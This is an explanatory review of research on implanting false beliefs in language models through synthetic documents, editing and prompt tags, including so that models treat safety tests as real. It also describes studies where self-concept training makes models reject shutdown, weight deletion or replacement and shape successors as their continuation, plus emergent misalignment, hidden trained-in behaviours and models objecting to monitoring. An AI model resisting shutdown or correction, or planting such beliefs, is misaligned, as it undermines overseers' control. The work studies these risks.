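The comparison also favours any transfer, because a model that starts with categories has already seen the invented names and the sentence style, while one that starts with biographies has not. This could explain why a related first lesson helps, but not why the order matters so much. One possible reason is that the useful first lessons led the model to compute the answers differently. The more a first lesson helped, the less the final circuit resembled the one that formed after the biographies, with a correlation of −0.76 across the twenty ordered pairs.

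## A false fact taught through documents: does the model believe it?

A false claim about something familiar is harder to teach than the invented names in FICO, which gave the model nothing to unlearn. Most cake recipes call for an oven at about 350°F (177°C), and language models are trained on many of them. Suppose a researcher wants a model to believe that professional bakers use 450°F (232°C). It is easy to get the model to repeat the number, but harder to get it to write recipes, program ovens and estimate a bakery's costs as if the number were right.

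*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives some reasons for wanting a model to believe something false. A model may behave better when it recognizes a safety test, so testers may want it to believe that it is in ordinary use. Developers might also want to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Neither plan works if the model only recites what it was taught without believing it.

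### Overwriting a single fact

The older approach is to find where a model stores a fact and change the weights there. The researcher specifies a subject, the old answer and the new one. For example, theedit might change the model's completion of "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" from 350°F to 450°F. Early on, researchers mostly tested whether the model gave the new answer when asked.

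Later work tested whether an edit also changes related facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen and colleagues, 2023) tested facts that the edit implies. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F should conclude that an oven that only reaches 400°F can't bake one. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tested whether a thing moved to a new category takes on that category's properties. If an edit turned sponge cake into a kind of pizza, the model should start recommending a very hot oven for it. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) points out that edited models often got such consequences wrong and reasoned incoherently over several steps.

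A more recent method, AlphaEdit, tries to avoid damage to other knowledge. It treats a table of weights W as something that turns a key k, the activations at the end of the subject, into a value v that leads to the answer. It then looks for a change Δ that satisfies

(W + Δ)k = v and Δk₀ = 0,

where k₀ stands for any key from a large sample of other text. In the plimmet example, where all the weights started at zero, the only such change is (0, 1.67, 0). It gives the plimmet the right score and leaves the otter and the violin alone.

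In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEdit, which they considered the state of the art in direct editing. They split a long description of each false claim into single sentences and made an edit for each one. The method did poorly on nearly every test. It often implanted one detail of the description but not the rest, and adding more edits per sentence didn't reliably help.

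AlphaEdit struggles here partly because it was built for short facts, such as a country's capital. The activations at the end of a subject also reflect everything before it in the sentence, so a long sentence gives a muddled key, while a short one lacks the context that would connect it to the others. A deeper problem may be that the edit is designed to have no effect elsewhere. A model that believed the 450°F figure should also change its answers about bakery safety and oven repairs, but the edit may leave those answers unchanged.

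Sutradhar and Roger's experiments build on synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that did best in Slocum and colleagues' comparison. They reuse false facts from Cohen and colleagues' dataset but do not use direct editing.

### Writing a world in which it is true

Wang, Griffin and colleagues at Anthropic described this method in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues refined it. It has five steps.

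1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The description also gives reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and thinks of specific documents of each type.
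3. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, then criticizes and revises each one.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They fine-tune a chat model on the mixture with LoRA, training it to predict each next token except those of the tag.

The long description settles questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of a year on Earth or something else would keep it the same. Without an agreed answer, the documents would contradict one another. The documents for one claim total about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate with a small Claude model.

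The tag and the web pages are meant to stop the model from bringing up cakes all the time. If every training text is about baking at 450°F, a model can reduce its error by expecting the subject everywhere. This resembles the priming in the Outlandish experiments, except that it involves a whole subject instead of a single word. A model taught a false story about the approval of the drug Relyvrio could mention the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy.

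Training on the web pages discourages this habit, because they are about other things. The model learns to expect the subject after the tag. Training doesn't count errors in predicting the tag itself, so the model learns what tends to follow the tag but doesn't learn to write it. Conversations don't contain the tag, so the model is less likely to raise the subject in them, but it still answers 450°F when someone asks.

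Slocum and colleagues tested both parts. Without the web pages, the model brought up the claim more often. When they also trained it to predict the tag, it believed the claim less on some tests. Even with the full method, models were somewhat more likely than before to mention the subject, which auditors can exploit.

### Does the model use the claim?

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether the model represents it like genuine knowledge. They taught Llama 3.3 70B one false claim at a time, using 24 claims at four levels of plausibility. Nine were egregious, including the one about cakes. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, five were false versions of events from before the model's training data ended, and five concerned events after that date.

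For each claim, the researchers compared document training with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and kept the one that worked best.

The first part of belief depth has three tests. In the first, the model does a downstream task in which the claim matters, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. The second uses causal implications, which are questions about a consequence of the claim that never mention the claim itself. For the cake claim, one such question is about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. The third uses Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from plausible assumptions. The model might estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out, and therefore on how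 hot they run.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers dropped answers it called ambiguous. The tests differ in what counts as ambiguous, so their scores are hard to compare. Suppose a model gives 20 answers, of which six assume 450°F, two assume 350°F and twelve mention no temperature. In the Fermi test, the judge's instructions class the last twelve as ambiguous, so the score is 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. In the test of causal implications, the instructions usually count such answers as fitting the truth, so the score would be 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. A high Fermi score therefore doesn't mean that the false claim comes up often.

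Prompting and document training both did well on these tests, except on egregious claims, and AlphaEdit did badly. Document training's success is more impressive because a prompted model can read the claim in its prompt, while the trained model has to apply something it learned from articles and textbooks to a programming task. The trained model also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all its training documents were in English.

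The results for events after the model's training data ended are harder to interpret. The researchers picked real events that had been surprising and taught the model that they hadn't happened. The model already found this likely before it was taught, so the teaching explains little of a high score on these events.

### Does it survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues then tried to get the models to reject the false claims they had been taught. In one test, they told the model in a system prompt that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the mistakes in a passage that assumed the claim was true. In a third, Claude argued against the claim over four turns.

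Prompted models often gave way in the debates, while models trained on documents mostly held their position, except on the egregious claims. Some even tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented world. But the debates may have been easier than they sound. In the one the paper prints, the model had learned the false claim that Kansas voters narrowly removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022. Voters actually rejected the change. The challenger never gave the real result and relied mainly on the weak argument that such a close vote could hardly have had legal effects so quickly.

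Stronger evidence had more effect. Belief in the false fact fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But when the search returned the false account, the original model also abandoned the truth, to a comparable degree for most kinds of claim. So the drop doesn't show that the implanted beliefs were shallow.

The researchers also tested whether longer reasoning would expose a false belief. They taught six of the claims to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and asked it for up to 30 steps, more rigorous analysis, as much thought as a person could manage in a full working day, or an exact number of tokens. None of these instructions reliably reduced belief, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes, weighed it against 450°F and chose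 450°F.

The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suggest that its training had never rewarded it for questioning its own firm beliefs. A later model rewarded for this might do better. Among the models they tested, which had from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

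### Does it look true inside?

A model could behave as if a claim were true while representing it as false. To check for this, the researchers trained a linear probe on activations from layer 35 of Llama, using 200 true and false statements about ordinary things such as airlines and plants. They then applied the probe to questions about the implanted claims, each with an answer attached. They counted the document training as successful if the probe labelled the implanted answer ("450°F") true and the correct answer ("350°F") false.

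Prompted models and models trained on documents both passed the probe on most claims, except the most egregious. But the prompted models often gave up the claims when challenged, which makes passing the probe weaker evidence of belief. The probe seems to detect what the model is treating as true at the moment.

The second test was stricter. Slocum and colleagues taught a smaller Llama model 20 false claims and 20 true ones through synthetic documents, and added 20 topics it had not been trained on. They trained a new probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every topic. This probe could learn whatever distinguishes an implanted falsehood from a fact. It couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents, because the 20 true claims came from them too.

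| Grade of claim | Example | Used in tasks after document training | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egregious | Cakes bake at 450°F | Less, and it varies by claim | Often weakened | Detected |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Widely | Mostly held | Detected |
| Event before training data ended | A golfer turned down a rival tour in 2022 | Widely | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
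| Event after training data ended | An uprising in Syria failed in December 2024 | Widely, but likely before training too | Mostly held | Missed all |

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probe was detecting. This second network rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and people can try to interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Some features in the probe responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected. Others responded to hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to go round the moon. A third kind responded to what is normal or conventional, and pushed the probe's output towards "true".

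That last kind may have more to do with style than belief. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, perhaps because their author knew the claims were odd. An implanted claim can therefore look different inside a model without the model disbelieving it.

### Why the cake claim stays fragile

The best predictor of success was the probability the model gave the false answer in a multiple-choice question before training. This accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests. Training was less successful for claims with a low starting probability, whereas in the Outlandish experiments a low starting probability meant that a text's side effects spread further.

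A likely reason is that the documents don't remove the knowledge that contradicts them. After training on 40,000 documents about hot ovens, the model still has what it learned from real recipes, oven manuals and accounts of how sugar browns. A question that draws on any of these can lead it to answer 350°F. In contrast, the model has learned nothing that contradicts a story about an event after its training data ended. The cake claim also resembles the penguin in McClelland's experiment, because it has to fit among concepts that conflict with it.

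Other results fit this account. Belief in the more plausible claims was already strong after 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious claims kept rising with more. Variety in the documents also mattered more for egregious claims. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in one egregious claim about programming fell from 80 to 50 per cent, while belief in the more plausible claims hardly fell. Restating an egregious claim in the trained model's system prompt lowered belief in it, perhaps because this drew attention to the conflict.

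### What makes the documents work

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of the documents affect belief. They started with poor documents, which contradicted the invented world in places, referred to the claim only vaguely and contained obvious gaps such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise them with one goal at a time. Making the documents agree with the description of the invented world, or state the claim more directly, strengthened the model's belief substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

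It also didn't matter whether the documents named famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. When the researchers began each document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, only belief in the egregious claims weakened. The original model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy when asked, but it didn't apply that judgement during training.

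This makes sense because training rewards the model for predicting the next token, whether or not the source is reliable. A fake-looking name at the top of a document therefore has little effect on what the model learns from the sentence about the oven. If every document gives 450°F, every update pushes the model toward that temperature. If some give 400°F or mention only "high heat", the updates partly cancel or don't reinforce a specific temperature.

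With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, a model trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on many kinds of document. It did much worse on causal implications and the other tests of whether it could use the fact more widely.

### The gap between prompt and weights

Core Francisco Park, who also led the experiment with words on a grid, reached a similar view with colleagues by using plausible claims instead. They wrote 75 news items about mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and current events, with five multiple-choice questions on the consequences of each. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. The model then has to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

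Researchers tested six sizes of Qwen2.5. Models with at least 3 billion parameters answered well when the news was in the prompt. The same models did poorly when the researchers fine-tuned them on the news itself and left it out of the prompt. The models had the reasoning skill but couldn't apply it to what they had learned from fine-tuning.

The remedy is to have the model write new training material while it has the news in its prompt. The researchers then fine-tune the model on this material without the news in the prompt. They compared three kinds of material. Paraphrases of the news helped little, and statements of its implications helped more. For the third kind, called Self-QA, the model writes questions about the news, then answers them in a separate conversation where it can see the news. For the cake claim, a question might be how long a sponge takes to bake at 450°F. Self-QA worked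 best, and in mathematics and programming it brought larger models close to their scores with the news in the prompt.

Putting the news before each question and answer in the training data almost completely stopped the method from working. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. Training raises the logit of the right token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If an answer has a probability of 5 per cent without the news and 99 per cent with it, 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.01 when the news is included. The model can then predict the answer from the news, so it has almost no error left to learn from. For the same reason, models may learn less than one would hope from textbooks, which define a term and then use it.

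As training made models better at answering from their weights, it sometimes made them worse at answering when the news was in the prompt, though longer training often reversed the decline.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Document training needs a new run for every claim, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that believes whatever appears in a special tag in its system prompt. Each training example has a false fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumes the fact. The model learns to predict the document but not the tag. After training on thousands of facts, it should learn to believe whatever the tag contains. A tester could then put "cakes bake at 450°F" in the tag and get a model that believes it.

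Contextual shadowing would help here. When the fact is already in the prompt, training on the document teaches the model less about the fact itself and more about how to write when a fact is in the tag. But this depends on a low learning rate, because at higher rates the model came to believe the facts even without the tag. The researchers also mixed in true facts, empty tags and facts irrelevant to the question, so that the model would otherwise behave as before.

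They count an answer as belief only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training, the original Qwen3-8B gave such answers 9 per cent of the time. After training on 100 facts the rate was 65 per cent, and after 10,000 it was 86 per cent. The larger runs also had more documents in total, but adding documents about the same facts helped little beyond about 100 per fact, so the higher rate probably came from the variety of facts.

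Pushback is harder to withstand. In this test, the model first gives its view of the fact. The user then asks it to reconsider because reliable sources disagree, and finally says they have checked those sources and tells the model to correct itself.

| Model, with a false fact in the tag | Still asserts the fact after both rebuttals |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.6% |
| Trained on documents with tagged facts | 47% |
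| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 55% |

Models trained on documents about a single fact resisted better than any of these. The reinforcement learning in the last row rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the tag. The main score measures almost exactly this, so, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, the model may have learned to stop mentioning its source while believing the fact no more than before.

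The researchers looked inside the models so that the check wouldn't depend on what the models write. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations from the middle layers into the words they point towards. They took the top ten words at the point just after the model had read the tag, and counted how many were words such as "false" and "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.53 such words for a false fact and 0.01 for a true one. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both.

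This suggests that the trained model no longer registers the fact as false, but it may have become less critical of prompts in general. For false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 after training. The count also did not predict which of the facts given to the model without reinforcement learning the model would defend under pushback.

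Model size may also be an obstacle. After training on documents, a model with 27 billion parameters acted on about 90 per cent of the tagged facts, but in at most 20 per cent of cases did it do so without citing the prompt. It was mostly following the tag. In early trials on a safety test, using the tag to tell the model that its situation was real didn't clearly change its behaviour.

The tagged method did have a clear advantage in limiting how much the model came to believe in unrelated, invented things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave invented things a 0.8 per cent probability of being real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact gave them 34 per cent on average, and the model trained with tags gave them 12 per cent. Teaching a model one falsehood through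 documents can therefore make it more credulous about unrelated things, although its confidence in real things did not change.

### Belief or a role?

A model that recommends baking at 450°F might be playing a character who believes the false fact, without believing it itself. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this problem for experiments that get models to lie, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. When a prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president, its reply included stage directions about its posture and gaze, so it was probably writing fiction. When told after prompts of this kind that it could stop role-playing, the model almost always returned to its usual identity.

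The effects of other prompts were harder to undo. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise, although convincing evidence could do it. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that some prompts do change what a model believes, but only in that context. A model could say the same false sentence as a lie in one conversation, as role-play in another and sincerely in a third.

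Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that training on documents does more than teach a model to play a role. They told a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that the false claims were true. It did well on direct questions, but its score dropped when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. It was also more likely to stop pretending when a wrong answer would cause someone real harm. In that situation, models trained on the documents stuck to the subtle claims and the false past events.

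They also deliberately trained a model to play a role, using conversations whose system prompt listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed the facts. It had apparently learned how to behave when asked to pretend, but had learned nothing about cakes. If ordinary document training taught only a role, we would expect it to fail in the same way.

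These comparisons rule out the possibility that the model is playing a role it drops when asked to or when the stakes rise. It could still be playing a role that it keeps up in every situation the researchers tried. A role kept up in all situations would count as a belief under the working definition, so the practical concern is that the model might drop the role in a situation nobody tried. Questioning the model may not reveal whether it would, because a model that is keeping up a pretence would also keep it up under questioning.

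A model can believe a false fact in only some contexts. One model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage about it. Similarly, a model taught to bake at 450°F might set an oven to that temperature but correct it in someone else's recipe.

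## A new idea of what "I" refers to, and the choices that follow

A developer can also teach a model a claim about itself. For a language model, the word "I" has no obvious referent. It could mean the file of weights, the process now running on a server, or the whole series of models that a company releases. The choice affects what an event means for the model. For example, if an operator shuts down one copy while an identical copy keeps running elsewhere, the shutdown ends what "I" refers to if that is the process, but not if it is the weights.

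In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, on five meanings of "I". Each model learned one meaning at a time, which gave 25 trained versions.

| "I" means | What else counts as "I" | When "I" ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | The same weights running anywhere | When no copy of them exists |
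| The running process | Nothing, not even a replay of the same conversation | When the process stops |
| The model family | Any version in the series | When the series has no members left |
| The goal | Any system that pursues the same goal | When no system pursues it |
| The preferences | Anything with the same preferences | When nothing has them |

### Descriptions without wishes

Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions about what "I" refers to, what else counts as "I", which changes it survives and when it ends. Claude Opus 5 paraphrased each question eleven times, for a total of 1,200. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the definitions to answer every question for each meaning of "I". The models being trained wrote their own reasoning for these answers, because training on empty reasoning makes a model reason worse.

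Opus 5 also checked every question and answer. The researchers excluded anything that stated or implied a preference, desire, intention or action, as well as value judgments and claims about consciousness or experience. A model could learn that it ends when the last copy of its weights disappears, but not that this would be bad or that it should try to prevent it.

With this filter, a model that refuses to let someone delete its weights has to make the step from "this would end me" to "I decline" itself, rather than just repeat its training data. It probably learned that step much earlier, from human writing in which people and characters try to stay alive.

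The filter may have gaps. Hao and Ho describe checking the questions and answers but don't mention checking the reasoning, which could have contained a preference. The word "end" is also not entirely neutral when applied to a self.

### What each version protected

In the main test, a maintainer proposes to end one thing permanently, for example by replacing the weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. The prompt says that both options meet the team's requirements and leaves the decision to the model. The table shows how often, on average, the five models rejected each proposal.

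| Proposal | Untrained models | Version whose "I" would end | Average of the other four versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Stop the process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Retire the model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report increases over the untrained models of 45 points for the weights, 52 for the process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for the preferences. But the results for the individual models, which the table averages, give changes of +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6, in the same order. The reported figures are much closer to the gaps between each version and the other four, so they probably measure those gaps. The gaps still show that the training had specific effects, but part of each gap comes from the other versions becoming more willing to accept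 the change.

The two weakest results have partial explanations. The untrained models already rejected nearly every change to their preferences, so training could hardly raise the rejection rate. Before training, gpt-oss usually declined to answer questions about itself, so its rejection rate for a new goal is based on only 9 of 64 replies. Without gpt-oss, the rejection rate rises by 16 points for a new goal and does not change for preferences.

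Rejection fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal would end something other than the version's own "I", which suggests that the training did not make models more protective in general. For example, versions trained to identify with the model family rejected the deletion of their weights 5 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent before training. The exception is the version that identified with its running process. It became more likely to reject three of the other four proposals, so its increased resistance may be partly general.

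In another test, the models chose which three parts of the current setup should carry over to a second deployment. Versions that identified with their weights put the exact weights first in 90 per cent of replies, compared with 5 per cent for the untrained models. Versions that identified with the family almost never put the archive of old checkpoints (saved copies of earlier versions) first. When Hao and Ho changed that option to the model series itself, including its planned successors, these versions put it first in 63 per cent of replies, compared with 8 per cent before training. This difference fits the definition, because a family can continue without its archive.

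### When an identical copy survives

The most informative test is a proposal to shut down the model's current deployment, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement. The replacement is either an identical deployment already running elsewhere or a model from an unrelated series. Hao and Ho separately asked whether an identical deployment would be "you" or a different individual.

| "I" means | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
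| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained models | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| The weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| The model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| The goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| The preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The versions that identified with their weights mostly refused to let a maintainer delete every copy, but mostly accepted the deletion of their own copy if the same weights would survive elsewhere. The versions that identified with their process refused in both conditions, because either deletion would stop the process.

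The models seem to have inferred their choices from the concept they learned, because the training described which copies count as "I" but never applied this rule to a decision about a shutdown. To produce the reversal, a model has to combine the rule with the fact that a copy survives. A general rise in self-protection would have made the models reject both replacements. A learned association between deleting weights and ending would have had the same effect, since both prompts mention the deletion.

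The inference is short, though, because the training dialogues covered both what counts as "I" and when that "I" ends. The scenario also doesn't specify whether other systems pursue the model's goal, so we can't tell from the definitions how a version that identifies with its goal should respond to an unrelated replacement.

### How much the choices can show

The scoring is unlikely to explain these results. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recorded the decision in each reply. Its labels matched a researcher's 97 per cent of the time, and most of the mismatches were on hedged replies. Hao and Ho also varied the order of the options in nearly every test.

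The scenarios are a bigger problem. Before training, Gemma always rejected a restart that would end its process, but always accepted complete replacement by an unrelated model. After training to identify with its process, it rejected the restart in only 22 per cent of replies, the opposite of the average effect. Small differences between scenarios can therefore matter as much as the concept, and averages over five models can hide this.

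In a test of whether models would approve a copy of themselves that had no practical use, the untrained models did so in an average of 15 per cent of replies, and the versions whose "I" could exist in several places did so in an average of 42 to 53 per cent. Gemma was an exception, approving the copy in 69 per cent of replies before training but in no more than 12 per cent in any of these trained versions.

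In another scenario, the models set up a more capable successor. The untrained models almost always trained it to follow the operator. In 43 to 48 per cent of replies, versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences trained it to see itself as their continuation instead. Hao and Ho say this goes against the operator's instruction, but the prompt contains no such instruction and leaves the choice to the model.

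Hao and Ho also interpret the successor tests as evidence that the models try to continue themselves. In one test, the trained versions usually let a successor keep the goal or preferences they identified with. But when Hao and Ho asked three of the models to set up a successor for an unrelated deployment, the trained versions made almost the same choices. The trained versions may have learned something about what continuity requires for any AI system, not only for themselves.

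All of these results are stated choices. No model had tools or access to its own weights, so the tests can't show whether it would act to prevent a deletion. Each scenario was also a single message, without the challenges that Slocum and colleagues used to test how deeply a model holds a belief, so the model might be playing a role that it would drop under questioning. Each version came from only one training run.

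### The same direction from different training runs

Hao and Ho measured only answers. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) also looked at activations. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about the self, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them.

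Researchers trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from a single core belief. The six beliefs formed three opposing pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. The reactions rarely named the belief. The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, one for each belief. They counted the reply to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer.

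The models chose the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, up from about 17 per cent, on kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, such as how to cope with a problem or why it happened. The training also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on "incapable" chose "I don't know" on factual questions about three to six times as often as models trained on "capable", though both could answer those questions correctly.

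Training runs with different random seeds changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98. This shows that the training data largely determined the direction, but the direction may not represent a belief. All the replies were short, casual and in the first person, and learning that style could also produce similar changes in every run.

Wu and colleagues ran two further tests of this. In the first, they estimated a direction only from questions about immediate reactions and added it to the activations of an untrained model. This moved answers to the other kinds of question towards the same belief, but the shift was at most 30 to 60 per cent as large as the shift from training. In the second, they removed the part of the weight change specific to one belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, among choices with the same positive or negative tone, the share that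 matched the trained belief fell from 51 to 45 per cent (chance is 33 per cent). Removing the part specific to another belief left the share at 50 per cent.

So one direction carries some of the belief, and the rest must depend on other changes. The belief may also be less about the self than the training data suggest. Models trained on their own reactions changed their judgments about two other people, Sam and Jordan, by similar amounts. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received without its situation, the effect in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the change was therefore a general preference for certain replies, regardless of the situation.

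### Other narrow lessons with broad effects

In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o in 2025 to write insecure code, and it then expressed a willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

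In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training on outdated bird names led a model to behave in ways typical of the nineteenth century on other subjects.

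Unlike Hao and Ho, who changed what "I" referred to, James Chua and colleagues (2026) changed what models claimed to experience by training them to say they were conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) reports that the models then expressed sadness about being shut down and objected to having their reasoning monitored, though neither response appeared in the training data. The models still cooperated on practical tasks.

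One explanation for these effects is that a model learns what kind of character would produce the training examples. Someone who slips insecure code into a program without warning may well be malicious, but a teacher who was asked for an example of it isn't necessarily. This would explain why the teaching version had no such effect.

There is evidence that misaligned models share a mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how much each attention head contributed to misaligned answers, and found that three of the five most important heads were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined. But Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found little sign of a coherent new character. They asked each misaligned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most models gave widely varying answers and often failed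 to name themselves or their developer correctly.

The content of the training seems to determine which broad effects appear. Wu and colleagues asked their own models the questions from the insecure-code work. Even the models trained on negative beliefs gave misaligned answers at most 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for models trained on data known to cause emergent misalignment.

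### Links that stay hidden until later training

In all of these cases, the broad effect appeared as soon as training ended, but Hahm and colleagues showed that it can also stay hidden. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 documents about an invented character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They mixed these documents, which included encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels, with ordinary web text.

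After this training, the models didn't talk like rubber ducks or discourage friendships. The researchers then trained them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style, and the models began to urge users to let their friendships fade. Across three invented characters and two models, the behaviour that the later training hadn't targeted appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers. It never appeared in models given the later training without the documents.

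The link was fairly specific. When later training taught Qwen3.5-9B a different style or interest, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers, compared with 49 to 93 per cent after training on the linked one. The model could also combine links. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After training on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 per cent of answers, although no document mentioned both that style and whisky.

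The documents may have taught these links more explicitly than ordinary text would. Another character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. The instructions for writing its documents stated that those who prefer another animal also prefer another tree. So when training on a love of cats did not lead the model to express a love of acacias, the model may have been following a rule learned from the documents.

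A developer who tested a model only after the document training would have found nothing wrong. But a system prompt that asked for the rubber-duck style also brought out the hidden behaviour in 45 per cent of answers, so developers can look for such links with prompts, which take fewer resources than fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues could also prevent the behaviour by training the model against it before the later fine-tuning, but only because they knew what to target.

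### Predicting how far a behaviour will spread

If a developer already knows which behaviour to watch for, its frequency on one subject can help predict its frequency on another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. They fitted the formula

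Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the two rates are linked. With made-up values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Rate on the training subject | Position on the curve | Predicted position for the other subject | Predicted rate on the other subject |
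| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | −1 | −1.5 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 16% |
| 84% | 1 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 98% | 2 | 0 | 50% |

For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the rates of a model they had left out of the fit, the line typically explained 94 per cent of the variation for flattery and 67 per cent for unsafe answers. In one exception, when they trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

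Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned on the training subject. Schreiber and Goldstein could usually stop training before misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90 per cent of the improvement at the task. Despite the apparent conflict, both results can hold, because near 100 per cent a small gain on the training subject is a large step along the curve. With the values above, an increase from 93 to 99.9 per cent would raise the rate on the other subject from 40 to 71 per cent.

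Restricting training to the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers, so the models could learn the behaviour with less spread. It made little difference for flattery, which spread almost fully to other subjects whichever layers were trained.

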